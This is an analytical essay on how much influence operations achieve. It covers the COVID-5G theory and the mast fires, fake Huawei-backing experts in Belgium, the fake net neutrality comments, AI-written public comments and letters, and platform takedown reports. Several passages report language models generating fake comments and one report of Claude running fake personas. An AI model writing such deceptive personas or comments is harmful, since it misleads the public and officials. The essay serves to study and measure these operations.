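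The German-language figures are similar. *COVID-19's (mis)information ecosystem on Twitter* (Shahrezaye, Meckel and colleagues, 2020) found 5,762 tweets that mentioned both 5G and the pandemic. Automated accounts posted 1.6% of them, or about 90 tweets in almost three months.

In *COVID-19 and the 5G Conspiracy Theory* (2020), Ahmed, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues studied the hashtag #5GCoronavirus in the week before the fires became national news. They ranked 6,556 users by how often each one linked other users in the network. Six of the top ten were ordinary members of the public, two of whom had fewer than 20 followers. The ranking measures a user's position in a conversation, not whether they persuaded anyone. In a sample of 233 tweets, 35% supported the theory, 32% rejected or mocked it, and the rest took no side.

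One of the top ten was an account called "5gcoronavirus19", which posted 303 tweets in about a week and existed only to promote the theory. Ahmed and colleagues write that closing it much sooner would have halted the theory's spread. That is very unlikely, because the account had 383 followers and supplied 3% of the tweets in a collection that covered only one hashtag on one platform.

These studies don't rule out a covert operation. All of them would count a troll who types every post by hand as human, and Ahmed and colleagues did not test for bots. Xu and Sasahara had no bot score for 18% of the users in their 5G network, including accounts Twitter had suspended, which are the most likely to have been fake.

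Bruns and colleagues considered whether a government was involved. In late February, posts suddenly increased in Romanian, Czech, Italian and other languages of eastern and southern Europe, which they thought was consistent with the Internet Research Agency's past activities. But restrictions on daily life were also starting in some of these countries, which gave people a reason to look for someone to blame. They saw no definitive evidence of state activity, and left the question of coordinated inauthentic behaviour for later work.

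### The claims of coordination

Some researchers were more confident at the time. Gallagher's article, which Bloomberg published on 9 April 2020, reported three claims that an organised campaign was promoting the theory:

- Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher at Hamad bin Khalifa University in Qatar, had analysed 22,000 interactions on Twitter. He saw "very strong indications" that some of the accounts belonged to a disinformation operation, with a strategy similar to the Internet Research Agency's.
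- Blackbird.AI, a company that monitors disinformation for a living, had counted more than 50,000 posts in 24 hours on Twitter and Reddit. It reported a rise in "inauthentic amplification", which its software detects from language, timing, volume and bot activity.
- The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit organisation, said it had seen "plenty of organized disinfo" on the subject.

None of them could say who was responsible, and Jones said he had not concluded that Russia or any other government was behind it. The article does not explain how he distinguished fake accounts from enthusiastic real ones. Real people who believe they have discovered a deadly secret also post the same message repeatedly and copy each other's wording.

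The number of posts is even weaker evidence. The 24 hours that Blackbird.AI examined ended on 8 April, six days after the first widely reported fires, when newspapers in many countries were covering them. Langguth and colleagues found that tweets about 5G and the pandemic peaked on 4 April, immediately after the first attacks. Of about 1.2 million tweets and retweets that mentioned 5G between January 2020 and November 2021, their classifier flagged only 11% as linking it to the disease.

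Some of the accounts Jones found may well have been fake, and a state-linked network could have joined in once the theory was popular. But there is no public evidence that such a network started the theory, or that the fires depended on one.

### The attacks on masts

Satariano and Alba reported more than 30 acts of arson and vandalism against British telecoms equipment in the first ten days of April 2020, and about 80 cases of people harassing technicians. Attacks on masts reached 77 by 7 May and 121 by 2 July, according to figures collected by Langguth and colleagues. By then there had also been 273 incidents involving technicians, most of them minor. One fire damaged the mast at Birmingham's Nightingale hospital, which the health service had set up for COVID-19 patients. The phone companies said that vandals had often hit older equipment rather than 5G equipment.

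Arsonists also attacked masts in the Netherlands, New Zealand, Cyprus and Canada. In Peru, in June, people who feared 5G kidnapped eight technicians.

The theory very probably changed what some people did. The police never identified most of the arsonists, so their motives are partly inferred, but the inference is strong. People who harassed British technicians said on camera that 5G would kill everyone, the kidnappers in Peru gave the same reason, and members of anti-5G Facebook groups celebrated videos of the fires.

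It is hard to say which message, if any, prompted people to burn masts. Bruns and colleagues point to a long post that included the words "Fire destroys all" and began circulating on 30 March, three days before the first British fires. It spread mainly in southern Africa, but groups with fewer than 500 followers each, named after British cities such as Leeds and Manchester, also shared it. The post may have given someone the idea, but nobody has shown that any arsonist read it.

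Langguth and colleagues found no spike in tweets promoting the theory before the British attacks. News coverage of the fires could then have inspired more of them, and users of the forum 4chan openly encouraged imitators.

Survey estimates of how many people believed the theory vary widely. In a British survey from May 2020, more than 20% agreed at least a little that 5G caused the coronavirus, but respondents could choose from four degrees of agreement and only one of disagreement. A Norwegian survey with balanced answer options found that 2.4% agreed with a milder statement, that the 5G network affected the spread of COVID-19. Even if only 1% of British adults believed the theory, that would be more than 500,000 people, so only a tiny fraction of believers can have set fire to masts.

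### Belief, anger and approval of violence

In *Pylons ablaze*, Jolley and Paterson (2020) examined why some believers might support the attacks. On 10 April 2020 they surveyed 601 UK residents through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants rated five statements about 5G and COVID-19 on a scale from 1 to 7, then rated their current anger on the same scale. They also read a short news item about the mast fires and answered whether the fires were justified and how likely they themselves were to do something similar.

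Belief in the theory correlated at 0.53 with approval of the fires and at 0.31 with willingness to take part, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most participants rejected both the theory and the violence, with average scores of 1.93 for belief, 1.72 for approval and 1.23 for willingness.

Jolley and Paterson conclude that anger explains the link, but in their estimates it accounts for very little of it. A one-point rise in belief was associated with a 0.44-point rise in approval of the fires, of which anger accounted for only 0.01 points, or about 2%. For willingness to take part, the share was about 5%. Someone who thinks a mast is killing the neighbours may approve of burning it without feeling particularly angry that day. The scale also measured anger in general, and the researchers suggest that a question about anger at phone companies might have produced a larger share.

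The survey has other limits:

- Participants gave all their answers at one time, so the results cannot show that belief came before approval of violence. People who already approve of violence may find the theory attractive.
- The sample was not representative of the UK. Of the 601 participants, 436 were women.
- Approving of a fire is a long way from starting one. If 200 people carried out the British attacks, a random sample of 601 would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of including any of them.

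These findings make it more plausible that the theory led to the fires. They do not show whether a coordinated campaign played a part, because belief and approval would be related in the same way whether participants had heard the theory from a troll, a celebrity or a neighbour.

### The fake experts in Belgium

In 2020 the Belgian government planned to restrict "high-risk" suppliers of 5G equipment, a category reportedly aimed at the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Graphika's *Fake Cluster Boosts Huawei* (2021) exposed a group of Twitter accounts that attacked the plan. The company investigates influence operations by mapping how accounts connect.

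The operators of at least 14 accounts posed as telecoms experts, writers and scholars, and used AI-generated faces as profile pictures. They criticised the policy on several grounds, including free markets, security and transparency, according to Global Voices (2021). Gizmodo reports that the accounts were several years old but began posting only in late 2020, and that the supposed experts claimed to be based in Belgium.

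The accounts mostly shared articles, some created by the campaign itself and others by real authors. Slashdot's *Corporate Trolls* reports that one was by Edwin Vermulst, a trade lawyer who had accepted payment to criticise the Belgian policy. The campaign was astroturfing even if his article contained nothing false, because the experts who appeared to agree with it were invented.

Graphika noticed the 14 accounts in December 2020 while investigating Spamouflage, a large pro-China network, because Spamouflage accounts had started retweeting posts about Belgian 5G policy. Twitter removed the 14 accounts after *The New York Times* asked about them, according to Techdirt's *Huawei Attempts To Rebuild Trust By Using... Fake Twitter Telecom Experts* (2021).

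Huawei officials had also retweeted the fake experts, and the company said it was looking into the matter, Satariano (2021) reported in *The New York Times*. This does not prove that Huawei ran the accounts, because its staff could have shared favourable posts without checking who wrote them. Chinese diplomats had shared posts from Spamouflage accounts hundreds of times, and Graphika found no evidence that they knew the accounts were fake. But a senior figure at Huawei Europe had also shared Spamouflage content, according to Chinascope, so the company's staff promoted fake accounts more than once.

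A contractor is another possibility. Techdirt cites an Oxford report that found 63 cases in 2020 of public relations firms taking part in online disinformation for governments or companies. Huawei had the most to gain, but pro-China accounts also take up industrial disputes that don't involve the company, such as one over rare-earth mining. The public evidence does not establish who ordered the operation or paid for it.

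The network had only 14 accounts, and retweets by Huawei officials probably supplied much of its audience. Those officials' followers are more likely to be employees, customers and trade journalists than undecided Belgian voters. The posts may also have reached some politicians and civil servants working on the policy, but nobody appears to have studied whether they did.

### What happened to the Belgian law

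Belgium's National Security Council decided in June 2020 to restrict high-risk suppliers, months before the fake experts began posting. In October, two of the country's three main mobile operators, Proximus and Orange Belgium, chose Nokia for their 5G networks. Huawei had therefore lost much of the business at stake before the campaign was properly under way.

The Belgian parliament passed the law of 17 February 2022 about a year after Graphika's report. Operators must now get permission from ministers before they use 5G equipment, and the ministers consider the risk that a foreign state could interfere with the supplier. The campaign failed in its main aim, because Belgium adopted the restrictions on high-risk suppliers that the fake experts had opposed.

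The campaign could still have won a smaller concession, such as more time to replace existing equipment. Comparing drafts could reveal this, but even a clear concession would be weak evidence that the accounts had worked, because Huawei was also making its case openly and operators that already owned its equipment had their own reasons to ask for more time.

The number of people who had to be persuaded helps explain why the two cases turned out so differently. One convinced person can burn a mast, but to stop the Belgian law, the fake experts would have had to win over ministers or a parliamentary majority, who could also hear from security services, allied governments and the companies.

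The order of events in Britain could wrongly suggest that a conspiracy theory led to the ban on Huawei. On 26 January 2020, a pro-Republican Twitter account suggested keeping Chinese 5G out of the West by convincing people that it caused coronavirus outbreaks. Langguth and colleagues found that the account had 29 followers and that nobody reacted. Over the next three months the theory spread around the world, and in July the British government reversed its January decision and banned Huawei from the country's 5G network. The government said new American sanctions had made Huawei's supply of chips unreliable.

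## Fake public comments and letters to lawmakers

Few Belgian ministers were likely to see the Twitter posts by fake telecoms experts who sided with Huawei. A campaign can also write to officials directly. US agencies must invite public comments before they adopt most regulations, and anyone can submit one online under almost any name. In 2017 one agency received nearly 18 million fake comments about its rules for internet providers.

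### How comments and letters reach officials

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make or repeal a rule normally publishes a proposal, accepts written comments for a month or more, and then issues a final rule with its reasons. The agency has to consider the relevant material it receives and answer significant objections. If it doesn't, a court can strike down the rule. One comment showing an error in a cost estimate can therefore matter more than thousands that only express support or opposition. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the act does not require agencies to consider the number of comments.

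The number of messages and the senders' addresses matter more for letters to legislators than for comments to agencies. Legislators do not have to answer letters or explain their votes, but they have an interest in knowing how many of their constituents feel strongly about a bill.

People who fake public comments or letters to lawmakers don't need to persuade the public. They only need officials to believe the messages are real, or to find it convenient to treat them as real.

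The more real people comment on a proposal, the more fake comments it takes to create a false majority. If *n* real people comment and a share *s* of them, more than half, support the proposal, its opponents need just over *n*(2*s* − 1) fake comments to appear to be the majority. If 60% of the real comments are in favour, opponents need 61 fakes when there are 300 real comments and just over 800,000 when there are 4 million. Most campaigns would be closer to the first case, since federal proposals rarely attract even 100,000 comments, according to Marcum and Paine.

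Until recently, a single comment could add up to 999,999 to the total displayed on regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments. The form asked commenters who attached a file how many people it represented, and the site added their answer to the count. In a test described in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) raised the count for one proposal from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September 2026. The false totals could mislead journalists, but officials who read the comments would have found far fewer.

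### The 2017 net neutrality comments

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules to enforce it in 2015, under President Obama. In May 2017, under President Trump, the FCC proposed repealing them. It received more than 22 million comments on the proposal, a record, and repealed the rules that December.

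New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published an investigation of these comments in May 2021. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports the main figures:

| Who submitted the comments | Position on the 2015 rules | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors for the broadband industry | Against | more than 8.5 million, fake |
| A 19-year-old in California | For | more than 7.7 million, fake |
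| An unidentified group | For | more than 1.6 million, fake |
| Everyone else | Both | roughly 4 million |

The industry's contractors supplied about 39% of all the comments and 47% of the fake ones. More of the fake comments supported the rules (9.3 million) than opposed them.

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, funded the industry's campaign. It spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. At that price, the 61 fakes in the example above would cost about $30.

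To gather comments for the group, a lobbying firm hired lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. According to Law&Crime, nearly 80% of the comments were supposed to come from people who had signed up for marketing offers, such as discounted children's films or free trials of "male enhancement" products, and had agreed on the same page to join the campaign. The rest were to come from online advertisements.

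The lead generators copied names and addresses they already had and claimed these people had agreed. One advertising company, which BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* identifies as LCX Digital, said it had signed up more than 1.5 million people. It had taken about 1.4 million of the names from stolen records dumped online in 2016, and most of the others from an earlier comment campaign. One comment opposing net neutrality carried the name of a man from Nassau County, New York, who had been dead for seven years.

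James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew about the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. But it found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. The campaign would have been astroturfing even if every signature had been genuine, because the companies were paying for what looked like spontaneous public support.

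On the other side, the 19-year-old, a college student, used software to submit comments under made-up names. The student did not need stolen identities or a budget comparable to the industry's.

The contractors also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. Of the lead generators, Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, Opt-Intelligence $550,000 and React2Media $150,000. Together these three were responsible for about 5.4 million comments. They had also worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns, helping to produce over a million comments to federal agencies and 3.5 million signatures on letters and petitions. In May 2023 James announced settlements worth another $615,000 with three more companies, including LCX.

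Few influence operations are as well documented. James's office had internal emails and could compare the names on the comments with the companies' records. Researchers who study fake accounts usually have to infer who runs the accounts from how the accounts behave.

### Whether the comments affected the repeal

According to the industry's emails, the campaign was meant to make the repeal, which was already expected, easier to defend. It would give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover". One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that the group wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

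Pai's decision was predictable. He voted against the rules in 2015 and predicted in a December 2016 speech that their "days are numbered", according to Fortune (2017). The industry's comment campaign began only in April 2017, according to MediaPost. Late that month, Pai again set out the case against the rules in a Washington speech covered by Pressman (2017). Trump, who made Pai chairman, had attacked net neutrality in 2014. The commissioners voted for repeal by three to two on party lines.

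In its repeal order, the FCC also said it had not relied on comments "devoid of substance" or on identical messages that merely took a side, and it refused to delay the vote over fake names. Pai repeated this in January 2018 in letters to senators who had asked for a delay, writing that the FCC does not make policy "merely by tallying the comments" (FCC, 2018).

These statements are weak evidence on their own, because an agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to deny that fraud influenced it. But the comments support the denial. In *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018), Ryan Singel of Stanford University isolated about 800,000 comments with unique wording, the ones most likely to come from real people, and found that 99.7% of them opposed the repeal. If the commissioners had followed the most credible comments, they would have kept the rules.

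The fake comments helped the FCC present its record as complete. The National Hispanic Media Coalition had asked it to add consumers' complaints about internet providers to the official record and allow time for comment on them. The FCC refused, partly because it had already received "over 22 million comments discussing consumers' view" of the old rules. Most of those comments were fake. The FCC gave several other reasons, including that the coalition had already submitted the complaints itself, so it would probably have refused anyway.

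The comments also explain little of what later happened to the rules. In October 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal by two votes to one but blocked the FCC from stopping states from passing their own rules, according to Techdirt's *The FCC To Field More Comments On Net Neutrality* (2020). Under President Biden, the FCC voted in April 2024 to restore the federal rules. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, suspended them that August and struck them down on 2 January 2025.

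The Sixth Circuit decided the case on its own reading of communications law. Courts had deferred to the FCC when it changed its interpretation, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. Supporters of the rules decided in August 2025 not to appeal, according to the case log in Law360's *In re*. State net neutrality laws remain in force. Both FCC reversals followed a change of party in the White House, and a court made the final change.

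No one appears to have traced what happened to the half a million letters to Congress. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to overturn the repeal, the opposite of what the industry wanted from its campaign, but the House never voted on the measure. The letters could still have influenced some individual members.

### How agencies respond to mass comments

Like the FCC, many federal agencies seem indifferent to the number of comments they receive. In *Lost in the flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022) examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns about rules proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency between 2012 and 2016. They found little sign that the campaigns changed the rules. Advocacy groups openly ran most of the campaigns, and the supporters who sent the prepared text were real people.

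Other comments do seem to influence rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on about 30 less prominent rules with the changes agencies made. The final rules tended to move towards what businesses had asked for, but not towards what other groups had asked for.

Both studies are observational. Advocates may save mass campaigns for controversial rules, on which an agency has already made up its mind, and businesses may ask for changes that officials were planning anyway. Companies also meet officials privately, so some changes that seem to result from their comments may result from those meetings. But one would expect this pattern from the law, since agencies have to answer technical detail and businesses can pay for it.

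This suggests that a false identity adds little to a comment with a good argument. Pai told the senators that the FCC gives no extra weight to a comment because of who sent it. If so, a company with a sound objection could just as well file it openly. A campaign might instead try to slow an agency down by sending hundreds of different technical objections, each of which staff would have to read and perhaps answer. Language models make such objections much easier to write, and the tactic would work even if every objection were wrong.

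### The southern California vote on gas appliances

A regional board that includes local politicians may react differently from the FCC to a large volume of comments. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. On 6 June 2025 its board voted on two rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters, whose emissions contribute to smog.

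The rules would have set sales targets for zero-emission appliances, starting at 30% in 2027 and reaching 90% by 2036, according to Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025). Manufacturers that sold more gas appliances than the targets allowed would have paid a fee, initially $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,490 premature deaths over 26 years. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five after what CalMatters (2025) called a "contentious, five-hour hearing".

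The following year, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that more than 20,000 of the comments against the rules had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that sells what it calls an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology reprinted the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign, including in a sponsored article. The board usually receives at most a handful of comments on an agenda item, but this time it received more than 30,000, according to Food Manufacturing's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Rules to Phase Out Gas Furnaces*. CiviClick's users or software may therefore have produced about two-thirds of them.

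It is much less clear how many of the comments were fake. The district's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. If those five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false comments would run from about 15% to 95%. They were probably not random, because people who learn that someone used their name may be more likely to reply. The district said it had too few replies to reach a conclusion. If it had reached all of 100 randomly chosen senders, it could have estimated the share to within about 10 percentage points.

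Most of the comments could also be genuine. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people in the region from the company's database. If about 4% of them agreed to send a message, the campaign would have produced 20,000 comments. That is a high response rate for unsolicited messages, but people in a database of advocates may be unusually willing to respond. Some of the people who denied sending a comment could also have clicked a button and forgotten.

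No one has established what the AI did, either. CiviClick advertises software that helps write a different letter for each person, but it did not answer the newspaper's questions. "AI-generated" in the headline could mean that software invented the comments, or that it drafted letters that real people then approved. Only invented comments would misrepresent how many people opposed the rules.

### What moved the air board

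According to agency insiders cited in the investigation, the emails "almost certainly influenced" the board. The insiders had seen how unusual the volume was, but the newspaper did not name them or quote any board member who said the emails had mattered. The district's spokeswoman would not comment on whether the emails had influenced the board.

Members who opposed the rules gave other reasons. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that the board was concerned about costs to property owners and manufacturers and about whether the electric grid could cope. Board members from Orange County wrote in the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* that the rules would overreach and cost $7 billion.

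The Orange County members also cited public opposition as a reason for their vote, but they pointed to speakers at the hearing. They wrote that more than 250 people "spoke out against" the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that about 250 people joined the meeting, and some of them came to support the rules. The emails could have contributed to the members' impression of a large, one-sided public response.

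There was also a great deal of open pressure on the board:

- A coalition that included Southern California Gas, the country's largest gas utility, had already got the rules weakened and delayed before the vote, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*.
- Klink said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.
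- The US attorney in Los Angeles, Bill Essayli, threatened to sue the board if it adopted them. The Los Angeles Times (2025) described this as a "stern warning" in its report on the day of the vote.
- In 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, which made the threat more credible.

Klink did not say who had paid for the CiviClick campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas, but the firm has more than 100 clients and he also runs his own business. The connection is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the utility paid. Canary Media reports that environmental and health groups have asked state and local officials for an investigation.

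With 12 members voting, the rules needed seven votes to pass, so two opponents would have had to switch. The emails could plausibly have swayed two members, but the vote alone can't show that they did, because many other influences were acting on the same seven opponents at the same time. Better evidence would be what each member said about the rules before the emails arrived, and any notes or messages in which members or their staff discussed the number of comments. The board also voted seven to four to consider weaker versions of the rules, which suggests that some opponents objected to the details and would have voted no even without the emails.

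### Emails to state legislators

In a 2020 field experiment, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators respond to letters written by AI (*The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, 2023). They sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,100 state legislators, almost all of those in the United States. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the rest using human letters as examples. Kreps and Kriner randomly chose which kind each legislator received. The emails took positions on six issues, including gun control, policing and health policy.

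Legislators or their staff replied to roughly 17% of the human-written emails and 15% of the AI-written ones. The gap is small but probably real, because with about 16,000 emails of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.8 points, or somewhat more because each legislator received four or five emails. Kreps and Kriner detected no difference on three of the issues. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

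The similar response rates show that few offices filtered out the AI letters, but not that the letters fooled anyone. Some offices send a standard reply to every letter and others never answer, so they would treat both kinds of letter alike even if their staff could tell them apart.

Kreps and Kriner measured replies and did not test whether the emails changed how legislators voted. Sending a polite reply takes an office little effort. A real campaign would also send each legislator far more than four or five emails, which might make the emails more persuasive or more suspicious.

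In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole measured how phone calls from constituents affected legislators' votes. They randomly chose Michigan state legislators to receive calls about a bill against bullying in schools. The calls raised the probability that a legislator voted for the bill by about 12 percentage points. That is far more than political ads usually move voters, but the estimate is imprecise because Michigan has only 148 state legislators. The callers were also real constituents, who could answer questions and might remember the vote at the next election.

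This is the best reason to think fake letters could influence legislators. If an office can't distinguish them from real ones, they might have some of the same effect, though probably less, because a call takes more effort than an email and an office that receives thousands of emails in a week can check whether the senders live in the district.

### Comments written by language models

The fake net neutrality comments were relatively easy to detect because so many had the same wording. In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (May 2021), Farrell and Schneier warned that AI would remove this clue by writing a different, believable comment for every invented person.

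In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used the language model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The federal website accepted them, and they made up about 55% of all the comments submitted. When Weiss asked people to tell them apart from human comments, they did no better than chance. He then told the agency and withdrew the comments, so the experiment could not show whether they would have affected the decision. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* describes the experiment.

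Real people also use AI to write to the government, so software that recognises AI-written text would not solve the problem of fake comments. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that language models had helped to write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator by late 2024. Most people who used them presumably had a genuine complaint. An agency that discarded AI-written messages would ignore these people but still accept a form letter that a contractor had signed with a stolen name.

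## What platforms' takedown reports measure

Investigators rarely obtain internal emails like those behind the fake net neutrality comments. Much of what outsiders know about networks of fake social media accounts comes from takedown reports, in which companies describe networks they have removed or banned. Wanless (2020) pointed out in *On Disinformation* that data from social media companies had largely shaped the understanding of influence operations. Takedown reports are good evidence that a campaign took place and give some idea of how far its posts spread, but they don't measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

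### How companies make the reports

An investigation can start with a tip or with a company's own software, which looks for accounts that registered together, post at the same times or repeat the same text. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) reports that Twitter investigated one network linked to Iran in 2022 after hearing from another company, and a second after government officials flagged it. Facebook found Fazze's accounts only after journalists had exposed the firm.

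The signals can mislead because an organised campaign can involve real people. In an essay in Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022), *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators*, three Twitter employees describe how Venezuelans received rewards for spreading their government's messages from their own accounts.

Investigators then try to work out who runs the network. The company can see internet addresses, login patterns and devices. Outsiders cannot, but they can look for other clues. In 2019 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, analysed 3.6 million tweets from 940 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Chinese government. The accounts claimed to be in many countries but posted during working hours in Beijing. Some also used internet addresses in mainland China from which Twitter was not blocked, which suggests official permission.

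Clues like these can link a network to a country without identifying the agency or contractor that ran it. Operators can also disguise their location. One of the 2022 networks had technical signs pointing to both Iran and Israel.

The company then removes the accounts if they broke its rules on fake or manipulative behaviour.

Each platform decides what to publish about the networks it removes. Meta usually gives the number of accounts, pages and groups, their follower counts, their advertising spending, and some examples. In a May 2025 report, it described a network aimed at Romania with 658 Facebook accounts, about 18,300 followers and $177,000 in advertising spending.

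Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) covers well over a hundred takedowns, most of them in two sentences that give the number of YouTube channels, their language and the side they took. One entry covers 157 channels linked to the United States that supported one American political party and criticised another. Google does not name the parties or the channels, or give the number of views.

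The reports almost never include a measure of attitudes or the number of real people in the target country who saw the posts. A company could estimate that number, but it would have to exclude the operators' own accounts and any engagement they had bought. In a report on the 2022 midterms, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote that US intelligence agencies do not analyse US opinion either (ODNI, 2022).

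### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations for Graphika, Facebook and OpenAI, devised a way to compare campaigns using only what investigators can see. He proposed six categories in *The Breakout Scale* in 2020 and revised them in an essay for Smith and colleagues. Investigators ask how many platforms carry the content and how many communities it reaches, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper.

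| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repeat a message and retweet only each other |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually with no response |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The pro-China network Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in several countries began to spread its content |
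| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two Internet Research Agency tweets |
| Five | Celebrities or prominent politicians amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn's use of leaked trade documents before the 2019 British election |
| Six | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan's summoning of the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation called Indian Chronicles |

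The scale grades how widely content spreads. In terms of the formula for vaccine content, it roughly indicates how many people saw a post but not how much the post influenced them. Nimmo writes that the scale measures "potential impact" and that measuring actual impact would require later analysis of much more data.

Nimmo's Breakout Scale is a coarse measure of spread. A partisan Facebook page with many thousands of like-minded followers can stay in Category One. A Spamouflage video about the pandemic in the United States reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers, few of whom were probably American voters. Nimmo recommends grading a long campaign moment by moment, and describes Spamouflage as a Category Two operation with occasional jumps to Category Five.

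An operation can get a high grade without achieving what its operators wanted. Secondary Infektion planted the trade documents that Corbyn presented, but his party lost the election. Category Six doesn't establish an effect either, because a credible threat is enough to qualify. Nimmo also puts the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 in this category, but well-known politicians and their real supporters had spread the false claims of election fraud that preceded it.

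The scale can also miss campaigns that don't try to go viral. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used its model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake personas, which built relationships with real users over time. A campaign like this could persuade a few people through long conversations and still rate low on the scale, but Anthropic did not measure whether this one persuaded anyone. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that takes such campaigns into account.

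### Six networks before the 2022 midterms

On 26 October 2022, Twitter gave researchers data on six networks that had posted about the US midterm elections. It had linked three to China and three to Iran. DiResta and colleagues, from the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets (84%) received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. Americans dominated the discussions the accounts were trying to join.

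The 84% figure makes the networks look somewhat less successful than they were. DiResta and colleagues count retweets as tweets, but likes on a retweet normally go to the original post. One account retweeted other people more than 300 times a day, so many of the tweets without likes may have been retweets.

The total also combines very different networks. One network of 16 accounts wrote 3% of the tweets but received 1.36 million likes, an average of 55 per tweet. Its accounts posed mainly as liberal Americans and used hashtags for people who promise to follow each other back. The largest account, "Alicia Smith", had 24,319 followers. The network mostly told opponents of Donald Trump what they already thought, so the likes are weak evidence that it changed any minds.

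Another network linked to Iran received few likes, but politicians responded to it. Its main account, 10Votes81, posed as a progressive advocacy group and had 2,244 followers. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and Senate candidate John Fetterman's account thanked it for its support. Real organisations listed it as a partner for a voting-rights event, and a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets.

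That quotation would probably put the network in Category Four, well above its ranking by likes. But the politicians' replies were mostly routine, and nobody has shown that the account won a vote for anyone. The account also promoted a petition against the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a gas pipeline in Virginia and West Virginia, but the following year Congress ordered federal agencies to approve the project.

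The smallest network had three accounts, which posed as Floridians opposed to Senator Marco Rubio. Someone using one of the accounts asked local organisers how to join an abortion-rights rally, then claimed to have a business trip. No tweet from the network received more than 78 likes, and Rubio won easily. Meta had removed related accounts in September, as part of the first China-based operation it had found that focused on Americans before the midterms. Meta described that operation as small, with little following (Paul, 2022, *Meta says it removes China-based propaganda operation targeting U.S. midterms*).

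### Spamouflage, or DRAGONBRIDGE

Google has published unusually detailed viewing figures for Spamouflage, a much larger network that it calls DRAGONBRIDGE. The table takes its 2022 figures from Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* and its 2023 figures from Butler (2024), *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*.

| On YouTube | 2022 | 2023 |
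|---|---|---|
| Channels disabled | 53,177 | over 57,000 |
| Channels with no subscribers | 58% | 80% |
| Videos with no views | 42% | 30% |
| Videos with fewer than 100 views | 83% | over 65% |

Google says that most of the engagement came from the network's own accounts. Many of the videos showed animals, food or landscapes and had no political message. One still contained "Lorem Ipsum", the placeholder text that designers use.

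These percentages can still amount to a large number of views. Google suspended more than 900,000 of the network's videos in 2023. If a third of them had at least 100 views each, that third had at least 30 million views in total. Google doesn't say what share of those views came from real people or what share were of political videos, though both may be tiny.

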